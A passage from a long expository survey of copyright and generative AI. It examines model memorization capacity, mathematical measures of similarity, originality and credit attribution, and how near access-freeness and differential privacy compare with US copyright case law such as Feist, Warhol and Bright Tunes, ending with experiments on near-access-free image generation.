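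Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier figure of about 2 bits, which came from artificial facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits for an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of an existing model, and treats its estimates as lower bounds, partly because training stopped early. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates about 0.8 bits for its own family of models. These estimates probably reflect architecture and training time as much as any universal limit.

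Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. If that capacity were divided equally among the tokens, the coat passage would get about an eighth of a bit, out of the 166 needed to store it, and a novel of 130,000 tokens would get 250 bits. At 4.6 bits per token, the median in Vijayavallabh's passages, even the full 32 gigabytes of the model's file could hold less than half a percent of the text, so the model cannot contain most of its training data.

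The average is a poor guide to whether a model has memorized a particular work. At 4.6 bits per token, a novel takes about 600,000 bits, so memorizing one would use 0.002 percent of the same model's capacity. Morris and colleagues found that, with enough training text and no duplicates, their models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. But famous books recur across the web, and researchers have extracted long passages of some of them from released models.

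### Facts, wording and plot

All these measures count information regardless of its legal status. Forty ten-digit phone numbers hold 1,330 bits, eight times as many as the coat passage, and Rural could not stop anyone from copying them. A model that had memorized the whole Kansas directory would do very badly on every test in this section, but it would not infringe copyright by printing the numbers.

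The more serious error is to miss infringement. A model could infringe by retelling a novel's plot in new words. The prefix test would not detect this, and the model's limited capacity would hardly prevent it, because a plot takes far fewer bits to store than the full text.

Reconstruction robustness can in principle cover this case, because the developer can choose a distance that compares plots instead of words. The bound is weaker for plots because there are far fewer plausible plots than plausible wordings. An attacker who starts with 1,000 equally likely plots has a κ of 0.001, and at ε = 5 she can succeed with probability at most 15 percent, compared with 2 × 10^-37 for the wording of one passage. The 15 percent limit holds only if the developer counts the whole novel as one training item.

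## Mathematical definitions of similarity and originality

The conditions described so far limit what a model can learn or repeat from a particular work, but they don't define when two texts are too similar. Cohen calls a precise definition of substantial similarity "perhaps impossible". Some researchers have nevertheless tried to define legal concepts mathematically, including similarity, proof of copying and originality.

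### Similarity as saved description

In *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022) measure how much access to the original work shortens a description of the accused one. They imagine two programs that both print the accused text y. The plaintiff writes the producer P, which can read the whole original x, and the defendant writes the reproducer R, which cannot read the protected parts of x. Both programs can also read a shared background without adding to their length. This background contains the unprotected parts of x and y, and a "context" of other relevant material, such as public domain books.

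A program's cost is its length in bits plus a charge for the number of steps t that it runs:

cost(M) = |M| + ⌈log₂ t⌉

The derivation similarity of the two works is cost(R) − cost(P). It is near zero if x doesn't help produce y. If y is a verbatim copy of x, it is nearly cost(R), the cost of writing y from scratch.

Counting running time prevents a program from getting a low score through brute-force search. If a publisher had posted a hash of the novel, a very short program could try every possible text until one matched the hash, but trying 2^100 texts would add at least 100 bits to its score.

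This example applies the measure to the coat passage, assuming that the background includes a text compressor that uses 3.3 bits per word, as if each word had a probability of 0.1. Writing the passage without the novel then takes 166 bits. The figures below exclude running time and the short instructions that both programs share.

| Accused text | Cost of R (bits) | Cost of P (bits) | Derivation similarity |
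|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 166 | 0 | 166 |
| Copy with five words changed | 166 | 38 | 128 |
| Copy with the words in reverse order | 196 | 30 | 166 |
| Same five details in the same order, all new wording | 166 | 116 | 50 |
| Different scene about a widow | 166 | 166 | 0 |

In the second row, P needs 21 bits to specify which five words changed and 17 bits for the new ones. In the third row, a word-by-word comparison would find almost no match, but both programs need the same 30-bit instruction to reverse the words, so it cancels out. Any other mechanical transformation cancels in the same way, including a cipher or a translation by a public dictionary program. Edit distance fails on such cases, and Scheffler and colleagues also reject it because it treats a copied list of facts like a copied novel.

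The similarity in the fourth row depends on a legal ruling. The row assumes that each detail is one of about 1,000 plausible choices and so takes 10 bits to specify. If the court rules that the sequence of details is an unprotected idea, the details move into the background, R is given them too, and the similarity drops from 50 to 0.

These numbers are closely related to the log-ratio that near access-freeness limits, because an ideal compressor uses log₂(1/p) bits to encode a text of probability p. Near access-freeness counts every bit that training contributes, but the description-length measure allows for filtration, in which the court first removes the bits that describe material nobody owns.

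In a lawsuit, the parties would first have to agree on the background. They disagree about what is protected, but the plaintiff has a reason to concede a lot. A whole novel takes hundreds of thousands of bits, so small differences in programming would hide a saving of 166. She does better to concede everything except the passages she says the defendant copied. Each side then submits the shortest program it can find, and the judge only has to run and compare the two programs. Nobody can compute the true minimum in general, but a wasteful program hurts only the party who submits it.

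Scheffler and colleagues apply the framework to six decided cases and reach the court's result each time. For *Feist*, they put all of Rural's directory and a list of every phone number in the state into the background. Both programs must still specify which listings Feist printed, and the directory contains no protected expression that could help, so the difference is close to zero. The most impressive result concerns the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967) was a dispute over the rules of a sweepstakes. If there are only 16 reasonable ways to write such a rule, R needs only four bits to specify the right one. The framework therefore reproduces the doctrine without a special rule for it.

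The six cases were not a hard test, though, because the defendant won on the disputed point in all of them. Scheffler and colleagues therefore never show that the measure comes out high where a court found infringement. They also don't compute any program lengths. For *Baker v. Selden*, an 1880 case about bookkeeping forms, and for *Altai*, they assume that the best programs with and without the original are about the same size. In *Altai*, that assumption follows from the court's finding that the works had no protected material in common after filtration.

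A court would still have to decide what is unprotected in each work, what belongs in the context, how closely a program's output must match y, and how many bits are too many. It would also have to check the context for manipulation, because a defendant could split y into two strings that each look random, add both to the context, and rebuild y from them with a very short program. The measure also does not address copying in fact, so the two poets who independently write the same poem would get the highest possible score.

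A more recent proposal, *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), has language models score works on concepts from EU copyright law, such as the author's own intellectual creation. This covers plot, character and narrative voice, which are hard to define in a program. But it replaces the court's judgement about what is protected with a language model's, which a judge could not check by running two programs.

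### The inverse ratio rule

*Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* (Chiba-Okabe, 2024) models how a judge or jury should infer copying from access and similarity, a question that Scheffler and colleagues leave out. Chiba-Okabe defends the inverse ratio rule, under which strong proof of access lowers the similarity required, but only for copying in fact. Some courts also applied the rule to unlawful appropriation, and Chiba-Okabe finds no clear justification for that.

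The model makes four assumptions:

- Nobody copies without access.
- If there was access, the probability of copying, α, never falls as similarity rises.
- The probability of access, β, never falls as similarity or the other evidence of access gets stronger.
- The other evidence of access bears on copying only through access.

The probability of copying is then α × β. The plaintiff proves copying if this product exceeds a threshold, normally one half in a US civil case. Stronger evidence of access can only raise β, so it can only lower the similarity she needs, which is the rule. With invented numbers:

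| | Slight similarity (α = 0.3) | Moderate similarity (α = 0.6) | Striking similarity (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence of access | 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09 | 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63 |
| Strong evidence of access | 0.3 × 0.89 = 0.27 | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 | 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.88 |

With weak evidence of access, the plaintiff needs striking similarity, and with strong evidence, moderate similarity is enough. Balganesh and Menell (2022) defend the rule in *Proving Copying*, arguing that moderate evidence of access and of similarity can jointly support an inference of copying. Their argument conflicts with the product, which never exceeds either of its factors, so two weak showings cannot combine into a strong one.

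The Ninth Circuit gave several reasons for dropping the rule in the Led Zeppelin case. Its judges had applied it inconsistently since 1977, often without saying whether it concerned copying or appropriation. Taken to its conclusion, the rule would make similarity unnecessary once access was certain. It also favoured the owners of popular works, since streaming services make access to them trivial to show. Four other federal appeals courts had already rejected it.

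Chiba-Okabe's theorem answers one of these objections. When access is certain, β is 1 and the probability of copying is α, which is only 0.3 for slight similarity. The complaint about confusion with unlawful appropriation is fair, and the theorem does not address it. The remaining disagreement is narrow, because the court said that access can still be circumstantial evidence of copying.

The model treats access as either present or absent. Someone who owned an album and someone who played its songs every night both had access, though the second seems more likely to have copied. If so, the fourth assumption fails, which would strengthen the case for some version of the rule. The rule does little to help a novelist who can prove that the developer trained on her book, because β is already 1. She needs an α above one half, and the court or jury has to estimate it from experience because nobody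 has measured it.

### Near access-freeness as evidence

Chiba-Okabe also uses this approach to ask how near access-freeness matters in court. The event bound can show before release that infringing outputs will be rare, but in a lawsuit that rarity is irrelevant to whether a particular output is substantially similar to the novel.

The condition does affect how much an output reveals about the training data. If other evidence gives a probability δ that the developer trained on the work, seeing a similar output can raise it to at most

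2^k δ / (1 + δ(2^k − 1))

In other words, the odds grow by a factor of at most 2^k. With k = 1, a probability of 0.5 rises to at most 0.67. With k = 10, even a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.91. Chiba-Okabe considers this benefit ethically questionable because it makes a developer's training data harder to discover. The benefit also disappears once the novelist has the training records.

Chiba-Okabe sees little reason for the condition to affect the finding of copying once access is certain. This seems hasty, because α depends on how often the similarity would arise without copying. Suppose that, when not copying, a model with access produces similar text as often as the safe model does. If it copies in a share c of its answers, α is at most 1 − (1 − c)/2^k. With k = 0.1 and c = 5 percent, this bound is 11 percent, far below what the novelist needs. The weak point is that the developer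 would have to establish c. In a model like Cohen's biased coin, every answer carries a trace of the training data, so c could be close to 1.

### Originality as distance from the typical

How far a work's protection extends depends on how original it is. Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, define the originality of a work c as its average distance d from what people typically create in response to a description x:

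Originality(c | x) = E[ d(c, y) ], with y drawn from P(y|x)

A work's originality can be measured as its average distance from other works of the same kind. Mickey Mouse scores high among drawings of mice because most of them look nothing like him. Nobody knows the real distribution of creative work, so Chiba-Okabe and Su draw many samples from an image generator instead and average the distance over those.

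They tested the method on pictures of Mario and Winnie the Pooh, using the generator SDXL and a standard measure of image similarity. Pooh scored higher for originality against "a bear" than against "a chubby, golden-yellow bear with a red shirt". That is sensible, but it means that whoever chooses the description x draws the line between idea and expression. If x is "a bear", Pooh's colour and shirt count towards his originality, and if x mentions them, they largely drop out. A court would therefore have to choose the description and the distance, and then decide how much protection a given level of originality earns.

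Chiba-Okabe and Su also use the score to make outputs more generic. The system generates several images and returns the one with the smallest average distance to the others. Their full method, PREGen, first rewrites the user's prompt into 20 variants that avoid protected features. On a benchmark of 50 famous characters, three generators produced between 28 and 41 of them when the prompt was the character's name. Rewriting the prompt and telling the generator which character to avoid cut this to between 1.3 and 6.7 on average, and PREGen cut it to between 0.3 and 3.3. Both methods assume that the character to avoid is already known, so the experiment does not show that the score can find protected works on its own.

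The method fails when the generator's typical output is itself a copy, as SDXL's typical "Italian plumber" seems to be a copy of Mario. Suppose the system draws 20 images and returns the one with the smallest average distance to the others. Ordinary images are 0.3 apart, and exact copies of a character are 0.6 from every ordinary image. If five of the 20 are copies, the system returns an ordinary image, but if eight or more are copies, it returns a copy. Memorization therefore lowers a work's originality score. The obvious remedy is to compute the score with a generator trained without the work, so this measure also needs a safe model.

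*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) also moves away from comparing two works and proposes a test of distinctiveness that uses distributions of works.

### Removing the work

*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) counts an output as infringing on a work if the generator could not have produced the output without that work in its training data, whether or not the two are similar. The paper models a generator as a rule that maps a set of existing works to the set of outputs it can produce from them. In this model, the generator can reproduce every work in the set, adding works never removes a possible output, and running the generator on its own outputs yields nothing new.

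Their simplest example represents works as points on a line and lets the generator produce anything between two existing works. With works at 0 and 1, every output depends on at least one of them, so nothing is permissible. Adding a third work at 0.5 makes only that point permissible, because the generator can still produce it whichever single work the developer removes. With more works, the permissible outputs run from the second lowest work to the second highest.

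Liang and Lu then ask what happens as the collection of works grows. If new works are rarely far from existing ones, and the generator can blend any two outputs, the permissible share of what it can produce approaches 100 percent. If breakthroughs keep occurring, it need not. Suppose works lie on a line and their distance from the ordinary follows an exponential distribution, a standard example of the case where new works are rarely far from existing ones. The most extreme of a million works is then about 14.4 units out on average and the next about 13.4, so roughly 93 percent of the range is permissible. With a Pareto distribution, a standard example of the case where breakthroughs keep occurring, the second most extreme work can be on average only half as far out as the first, however many works there are. Liang and Lu conclude that single works will stop limiting much of what a generator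 may produce in fields where innovation is incremental, possibly including genre fiction, while breakthrough works may continue to do so.

The criterion is broader than copyright law in some cases and narrower in others. Liang and Lu want it to cover imitations of style, such as a paragraph in the manner of Cormac McCarthy that copies none of his sentences. It would also protect facts. If Rural's directory were the only source of a subscriber's phone number, any output containing the number would infringe under the criterion, contrary to *Feist*. Repeated works, however, lose protection. Liang and Lu prove that adding an infringing output to the collection enlarges the permissible set, because the generator then has a second way to produce that output. A pirate who posted the coat passage would therefore weaken the novelist's claim.

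They offer an extension in which the developer removes a group of works together, and a court would have to decide which works belong in the group. They present the criterion as a complement to existing law. To apply it, a court could compare the model with others whose training data lacked the work. The court would also have to define "could not", since an ordinary language model gives every text some positive probability. A probability of 10^-50 for the coat passage clearly qualifies, but one in 100,000 for a five-word phrase might not.

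### Credit instead of independence

Livni, Moran and colleagues (2024), in *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression*, allow an algorithm to depend on a work as long as it credits the work. Their definition, counterfactual credit attribution, requires the algorithm to return a list of credited training items with its result. For each item, the algorithm must either always credit it or, in the runs where it does not, produce results distributed almost as if the item had been absent. "Almost" has the same meaning as in differential privacy, with the same ε and δ. An algorithm that credits no items must be differentially private, and one that always credits every item satisfies the definition trivially, so the guarantee is stronger when the list is short.

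Livni and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn any simple classification task that is learnable at all, with ε = δ = 0 and a list of credited examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of training examples. If the choice of whom to credit must also be private, the advantage mostly disappears.

Counterfactual credit attribution is harder to guarantee for text generators. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, study models that draw on a database while answering and credit its documents. They first show that a model can satisfy the definition perfectly at every word but violate it over the whole text.

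Their counterexample has one document and two-letter texts. The model starts with "a" 1 percent of the time and "b" otherwise, with or without the document. With the document, it always writes "a" after "b" and credits the document. After "a", it writes "a" with credit half the time and "b" without credit half the time. Without the document, it always writes "a" after "b" and "b" after "a". Each step meets the definition with ε = δ = 0, but a complete text without a credit is always "ab", which a model without the document would write only 1 percent of the time.

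Cohen and Zhang also prove that adding credits to an existing model without changing its outputs can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of the text. The proof covers the worst case with δ = 0, and they leave open whether allowing small changes to the outputs would help.

Copyright generally requires permission, and credit does not count as permission unless a licence provides for it. Livni and colleagues say that their definitions capture only part of copyright. A credit would tell the user whose work to check, but she or a court would still have to judge whether the output takes that work's protected expression. The credit can also point to the wrong person. If the database contains both the novel and a review that quotes the coat passage, a model can meet the definition by always crediting the review instead of the novel, because removing the novel would change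 nothing.

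## Legal analysis: where the guarantees are stricter or looser than the law

Near access-freeness and differential privacy limit how much a model's output can depend on any one work. Elkin-Koren and colleagues conclude that these criteria are too strict in some respects, because copyright lets later authors depend on earlier works in many ways, and too loose in others, because copyright can also forbid indirect copying through another work.

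### Lawful uses that the criteria suppress

The US Constitution lets Congress grant copyrights to promote progress, and Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that this requires leaving later authors plenty of earlier material to build on. Authors can use some of it because the copyright has expired, some because copyright never covered it, and some because their particular use is lawful.

Works whose copyright has expired are the easiest to accommodate, as they partly concede. A developer can train on public-domain books as usual and apply the limits only to the rest of the data. This works for whole books but not for the unprotected parts of protected works. In one of their examples, two photographers take portraits of the same person. Anyone may depict the face, but copyright may protect each photographer's lighting and composition. Both criteria treat a portrait as a single item, so they limit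 what a model learns about the face as much as what it learns about the lighting.

Near access-freeness can be stricter than copyright law when a fact appears in only one source. Jay Robert Nash wrote books arguing that the man shot in 1934 was not the gangster John Dillinger, and a court let CBS draw heavily on his theory and evidence because copyright does not protect historical facts. If one of Nash's clues appeared in no other source, a near access-free model would have to behave almost like a model that never learned it, so it could hardly ever mention the clue.

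How much this matters depends on k, because a large k can allow short facts while still restricting long passages. If a ten-digit phone number appears in only one work, a safe model gives it a probability of 10^-10, or a surprisal of 33 bits. With k = 20, the real model can produce the number at most about once in 10,000 attempts. With k = 40, the definition no longer restricts the number but still keeps the probability of the coat passage below about 10^-38.

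No value of k separates facts from expression in general, though. Retelling the passage's five details in their original order takes about 50 bits, and a court might protect that sequence. Stating two phone numbers, which copyright doesn't protect, takes 66 bits, so any k large enough to let the model state both also lets it retell the scene.

The complaint about ideas is weaker, because most ideas occur in many works. In *Nichols v. Universal* (1930), the Second Circuit let a film company use the situation of a popular play, in which the children of a Jewish and an Irish family marry and their fathers quarrel. A model trained without that play would still learn the situation from other works, so neither criterion would do much to suppress it.

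Fair use is a bigger difficulty because it depends on purpose. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a commercial parody could be fair use, although the rap group 2 Live Crew had taken recognisable parts of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". A parody has to borrow enough for the audience to recognise its target. The criteria limit borrowed words in the same way in a parody as in a pirated copy.

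Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that a developer can't make room for parody just by choosing one safe model that was trained on the novel and borrows from it only lawfully. The released model must also stay close to the safe model of every other work. Suppose the safe model for a cookbook was trained on the half of the data without the novel. It would almost never write the parody, so the released model must almost never write it either, although the cookbook's owner has no complaint about it. To allow the parody, the developer would need every safe model to draw on the novel.

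That rules out the two models CP-Δ trains on separate halves of the data, but not safe models that each omit a single work, since all but one of them are trained on the novel. But for the novel itself, the developer would still need a model that borrows only what a court would allow, and if she could build one, she would have little need for the definition.

### Expression that arrives by another route

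Elkin-Koren and colleagues illustrate the opposite error with the facts of *Warhol v. Goldsmith*. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith licensed her portrait of the musician Prince as a reference for one illustration, and Andy Warhol made a series of 16 works from it. A model trained on the Warhol series but not on the photograph could produce an output that draws on Goldsmith's expression through Warhol's pictures. That output may infringe her copyright, even if the Warhol pictures were fair use.

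The calculation behind CP-Δ is badly wrong here. If the developer assigns each of the 16 pictures to one of two halves of the data at random, the chance that either half contains none of them is about 1 in 33,000. Both models will almost certainly have learned from Goldsmith's expression, so their agreement is no evidence of independence. A developer who checks the data for the photograph itself will not find it.

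In music cases, plaintiffs who own a composition regularly prove access by showing that the defendant heard a recording of it. They don't need to show that the defendant saw the sheet music.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues also worry that a reader might assemble snippets into a whole book. Authors made this complaint about search results in the Google Books case, and the court rejected it partly because Google had limited the snippets and blocked some pages. The worry seems weaker for differentially private training. If 130 web pages each quote a different page of a novel, the guarantee covers each quotation separately, and the model remains unlikely to reproduce the exact text of each. This protection fails where the quotations overlap, or where the plot is spread over all of them.

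### A sufficient condition

Cohen completely agrees with these complaints, but calls the claim that copyright reduces to privacy a straw man. No formula captures the whole law, so its designer has to choose which way to err, and Cohen wants a sufficient condition for avoiding infringement. Such a condition can suppress lawful parodies, and later work may relax it, but it can't let the coat passage through just because ten reviews quote it. Cohen therefore answers the second complaint by requiring golden data.

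I think of this as a good answer to the logical objection and only a partial one to the policy objection.

 

A developer can build a model that cannot parody a novel without taking away anyone's legal rights. But a court that treated failure to meet a formal criterion as proof of infringement would make lawful parodies unlawful. Elkin-Koren and colleagues also object to providers using the criteria as filters, because the public would lose lawful material without any court having ruled on it. They would rather use the mathematics to measure how original the elements of a work are, and let a judge decide whether there was infringement.

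### Copying from somewhere else

Vyas and colleagues hoped for a low rate of infringing outputs, and also suggested that a defendant could answer a lawsuit by showing that the output is close to something produced without access to the work. Lee and colleagues reply that this gets the law wrong, because "it is not a defense" that you would otherwise have copied the work from somewhere else. In their example, a man who copied an ode by Shmeats cannot excuse himself by saying he would otherwise have copied the identical ode by Keats.

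Suppose the real model and the safe model are equally likely to answer some prompt with the coat passage. The value of k is the same however the safe model came to produce the passage, but the comparison helps the defendant only if the passage is a string of clichés that a model would write without help from any particular book. If the safe model learned the passage from reviews that quote the novel, both models are copying the novelist. If it learned the passage from another writer who independently composed the same words, the real model may still have taken them from the novelist.

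Cohen accepts that the proposed defence fails. A user whose output is substantially similar to the novel had access to it through the model. If the two texts are strikingly similar, the plaintiff may not need to prove access separately. Cohen concludes that the idea of access is misleading in near access-freeness, and that the definition protects people only by making similar outputs rare.

A low probability bound does little to help a defendant once a lawsuit has begun. With k = 1, the model should produce the coat passage at most twice in 10^50 attempts. If the novelist has a printout of it, the most likely explanation is that the certificate is wrong, perhaps because the safe model's data included a review quoting the passage. Even if only one certificate in a million has such a flaw, a flaw is far more probable than the model producing the passage under a valid certificate.

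### George Harrison's memory

A judge considering independent creation asks whether one text actually came from the other. The formal criteria measure how likely the text would have been without the source. The two tests often give the same answer, because a match that would be unlikely without the source is good evidence of copying.

George Harrison lost on such evidence in *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd.* (1976), decided by the federal trial court in Manhattan. The owner of the 1962 song "He's So Fine" sued over Harrison's "My Sweet Lord". Both songs repeat one short phrase four times and then repeat another, with the same grace note at the same point. Each phrase was common, but Harrison's expert admitted that he had never come across this sequence elsewhere. "He's So Fine" had topped the US charts for five weeks and had been a hit in England, so Harrison clearly had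 access to it.

Harrison said the song grew out of improvising on two chords backstage in Copenhagen. The judge believed that he had not used the earlier tune deliberately but still found him liable, reasoning that Harrison's subconscious knew the combination had already worked in a song he did not consciously remember.

A calculation of how likely "My Sweet Lord" would have been without "He's So Fine" would also have gone against Harrison. It would have favoured him if many songwriters in 1970 could easily have written the same tune. Even then, a judge could have found copying if a studio tape had shown a musician playing the record of "He's So Fine" and picking out its notes.

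Lee and colleagues call subconscious copying a surprisingly good fit for AI generation. In their example, a user running her own image model asks it for an "ice princess" and gets Elsa from *Frozen*. They compare the model's internals to the contents of George Harrison's brain, since both are useful but nobody can fully inspect them, and they conclude that she is liable as he was. They admit that this may be unfair to her, but add that the ruling was not entirely fair to Harrison either.

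Lemley writes that similarity in AI outputs cannot be explained by subconscious copying by the AI. This is sound for the case he mainly discusses, in which two users get similar pictures because they typed similar prompts. It is less persuasive when an output matches a training item, since the item can influence the output directly through training. Lemley also rejects a broader argument by Christopher Buccafusco, a law professor, that most supposed independent creation by humans is really subconscious copying. If Buccafusco were right, fewer users would be blameless in Cohen's sense than the theorem needs, because nearly everyone who writes has read a lot.

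### What a clean room proves

The law makes some use of hypothetical comparisons. In the 1980s Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor chip. NEC's engineer had studied Intel's code. For the trial, an outside engineer who had not seen Intel's code wrote a new, clean-room version for NEC from the specifications, and this version also resembled Intel's in places. According to SmarterMSP, a trade blog, the court treated clean-room development as persuasive evidence that NEC had not infringed.

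The outside engineer's code served the same purpose as a safe model. It showed that someone without access would have written similar instructions, so the resemblance could come from the task and the hardware. In the part of *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp.* (1989) on whether copyright covers microcode, the judge had left for the infringement stage the question of how many ways an idea can be expressed. He required the alleged infringer to show that the options were limited.

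A developer could offer a safe model as the same sort of evidence, but it would help only with predictable text. If a model trained without the novel also writes "she was alone now", the novelist has a weak claim to those words. If it never writes the coat passage, the comparison supports her case. The precedent carries limited weight because it is a trial court's ruling about functional code, and because Intel had also forfeited its copyright. The Los Angeles Times's *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory* reports that the forfeiture occurred because licensees sold chips without the required notices. Tech Monitor describes it as comparatively minor, since the judge had found no infringement anyway.

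### Training records and membership tests

A training log that lists the novel proves directly that the developer had access to it, even if a membership test on her model scores no better than chance. She might also argue that the test result means she should not be treated as having had access, but the test is only one way of detecting access. Similarly, Harrison's failure to remember "He's So Fine" did not change the fact that the song had spent weeks in the charts.

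Even without the log, a negative test is weak evidence that the novel was not in the training data. At ε = 5, the best test with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 may miss 85 percent of real uses. Someone who initially put the chance that the novel was in the data at 50 percent should therefore lower it only to 46 percent after a negative result.

A model can also have a low score and still copy verbatim, because it can learn the coat passage from reviews whether or not the novel is in the data. It could then print the passage on request, and the log would still show access.

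If the novel was not in the data, good records help the developer. Lee and colleagues compare this with *Selle v. Gibb* (1984), which the Bee Gees won after submitting a work tape of themselves composing "How Deep Is Your Love". They think a complete record of training would be at least as good as evidence, though it would be difficult to show that the data also contained no derivative of the plaintiff's work. The user may also have supplied the text in her prompt, which only the service's logs would reveal.

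Without such records, a court may infer copying from the match alone. Lemley cites US decisions in which courts treated a similarity too close to be an accident as evidence of access. In a 1982 music case summarised by GW Law, however, an Ontario judge found a remarkable similarity between the plaintiff's melody and the defendants' pieces but refused to infer unconscious copying, because nothing connected the defendants with the plaintiff's work.

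### Characters

The worst mismatch between the criteria and the law involves famous characters, and is sometimes called the Snoopy problem. US courts protect a distinctive character separately from any one picture of it. To qualify, a character needs physical as well as conceptual qualities, consistent traits that make it recognisable wherever it appears, and some unique elements of expression. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that the Batmobile qualified. The owner can win without identifying which drawing the defendant copied.

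An image model that sees thousands of pictures labelled "Snoopy" learns what they have in common, which is very nearly what the court's test describes. It can do this without retaining any single picture, which is why image generators often draw a famous character on request but rarely reproduce a particular complicated painting. They can also draw a character the user doesn't want. Lee and colleagues show Midjourney, an image generator, producing something that looks like C-3PO from *Star Wars* when asked for "a golden robot which is not c3po".

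If 5,000 training images show Snoopy, a model trained without one of them draws him just as well, so a model can satisfy near access-freeness with respect to that image and still reproduce Snoopy. Under the general group rule, differential privacy would need ε = 0.001 per image to give all 5,000 together a guarantee of ε = 5. With ε = 0.001, no single training image could change the probability of any result by more than 0.1 percent, apart from δ, and the model would learn very little.

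The developer could instead remove every image that stems from Snoopy and compare her model with one trained on what is left. That comparison would catch the problem, but she would need to find every picture of a Snoopy toy or parade balloon and every fan drawing, then do the same for every other character.

An artist's style and a character are statistically similar because both are patterns shared by many pictures, but copyright protects only the character. Applied picture by picture, both criteria allow a model to reproduce either one, so they are looser than the law for characters. Treating all of an artist's work as a single item would protect a character that only its creator draws, but it would also restrict the artist's style, which the law leaves free.

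### Seven cases

The table applies each criterion to one output at a time. The safe model is trained on everything except the work in question, k is 20 bits, ε is 5, counting each whole work as one item, and δ is negligible. The last column refers to a test for long verbatim or near-identical copies.

| Output | Likely result in a US court | Near access-freeness | Differential privacy | Test for exact copies |
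|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coat scene in new words, with the same five details in order | May infringe | At most 1 in a billion, unless other items retell the scene | At most about 10^-13, with the same exception | Misses it |
| Snoopy, after training on thousands of images | Probably infringes | Allows it | Allows it | Misses it |
| A new picture in a living painter's style | Lawful | Allows it | Allows it | Clears it |
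| Ten words of the novel quoted in a review | Usually lawful | At most 1 in 10,000, unless the prompt contains them | At most 1 in 67 million, with the same exception | Too short to count |
| A parody of the novel | Often fair use | Suppresses the borrowed words, unless they recur in the data | Same | Flags long borrowings |
| The novel's dialogue, learned from a licensed film script | May infringe the novel | Allows it, because the safe model also had the script | Limits it, because the script is an item | Flags it if the tester has the novel |
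| A chance match with a novel that left no trace in the data | Lawful | Allows it | Allows it | Flags it |

The licensed script is the only case in which differential privacy and near access-freeness clearly give different results. Differential privacy limits the influence of every item, licensed or not, whereas near access-freeness depends on someone noticing that the script contains the novel's expression. Removing derivative works from the safe model's data would eliminate this difference.

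The results for quotation and parody in the table depend heavily on how famous the source is. People mostly quote and parody famous works, whose words recur in the training data, so the criteria will often allow these uses. They will also allow plain copies of the same words. The law on short quotations is also less settled than the table suggests. Lemley mentions a court that treated six words as enough for protection, a decision he thinks was wrong.

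### Who should pay

Some infringing outputs will get through under any of these criteria, and under present law the user, the provider or both may be liable for them. Lee and colleagues suggest that a user who asks for "elsa and anna from frozen" looks like the customer of a self-service copy shop, who is the direct infringer. If she asks for "heroic princesses" and gets Elsa and Anna, the provider looks more like a bookshop that stocks pirated editions. If she asks a service built to write film sequels for the screenplay of *Frozen 3*, both may be liable.

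In theory, clean-room protection puts the provider at fault for copying if the training data was not golden, and the user at fault if she was not blameless. But nobody can check whether a user was blameless, so Cohen proposes dropping that half of the test and making the provider pay whenever the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts for each side would examine the data and testify.

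The user's risk depends heavily on what counts as "too often." Suppose she has a 10^-9 chance of copying the novel in the clean room, and the model is trained at ε = 5 with a negligible δ. If the novel's expression appears in one item, her real chance of copying it is at most about 1.5 in 10 million. The limit rises to about 2 in 100,000 with two items and about 1 in 300 with three. If the provider must pay whenever the expression appears in two or more items, the user bears only the smallest of these risks.

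Applying the rule would be easier than building a golden dataset, because the developer of such a dataset has to compare every pair of items, while experts in a lawsuit need only compare one work with each item. Cohen calls the count a question of fact, but that is a little optimistic, because deciding whether a fan's drawing is a copy of a character still takes a legal judgement.

The rule places no restrictions on the user, so it would also cover someone who set out to copy a famous work. Cohen accepts this to protect everyone who might be innocent. Providers could pass some of the cost to their data suppliers by requiring them to record what each item derives from and to pay when the records are wrong.

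Many providers already promise to cover their customers' copyright liability, with exceptions. As of June 2025, OpenAI's terms excluded cases in which the customer had modified the output, combined it with other companies' products, or lacked the right to use the input. Cohen considers such limits sensible but hard to apply, since the parties may have to reconstruct how the customer made the finished work. These limits also exclude a lot of ordinary use, such as asking for a wedding toast and rewriting two of its sentences.

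Cohen's rule would cover the user if the copied work appeared repeatedly in the data. If it appeared only once, she would bear the loss, which the rule justifies on the grounds that differential privacy makes such a loss unlikely. A provider that trained without noise could not make the same argument, since its model might have memorized a passage from a single copy.

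## Experiments on near-access-free generation

Cohen's counterexamples do not settle how the near-access-free algorithms behave on ordinary models. Several groups have run the algorithms since 2023. Most choose a small set of texts or pictures to protect and train a model on them until it can reproduce them, so that they know exactly what it should not output.

### Planted photographs

Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. They planted copies of two photographs from outside the training set, enough to make up about 2 percent of the data. They then trained three diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many small steps. They trained p on all the data, and q₁ and q₂ each on half the data and one of the planted photographs. Each model learned to reproduce the planted photographs in its training data.

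For each picture that p produced, Vyas and colleagues computed the log-ratio against q₁ and q₂. The values formed two separate humps, and every picture in the upper hump was a copy of a planted photograph. A threshold of k = 500 bits rejected 3.5 percent of p's pictures. They found no copies among 2,000 pictures from the filtered model, either by eye or by pixel distance.

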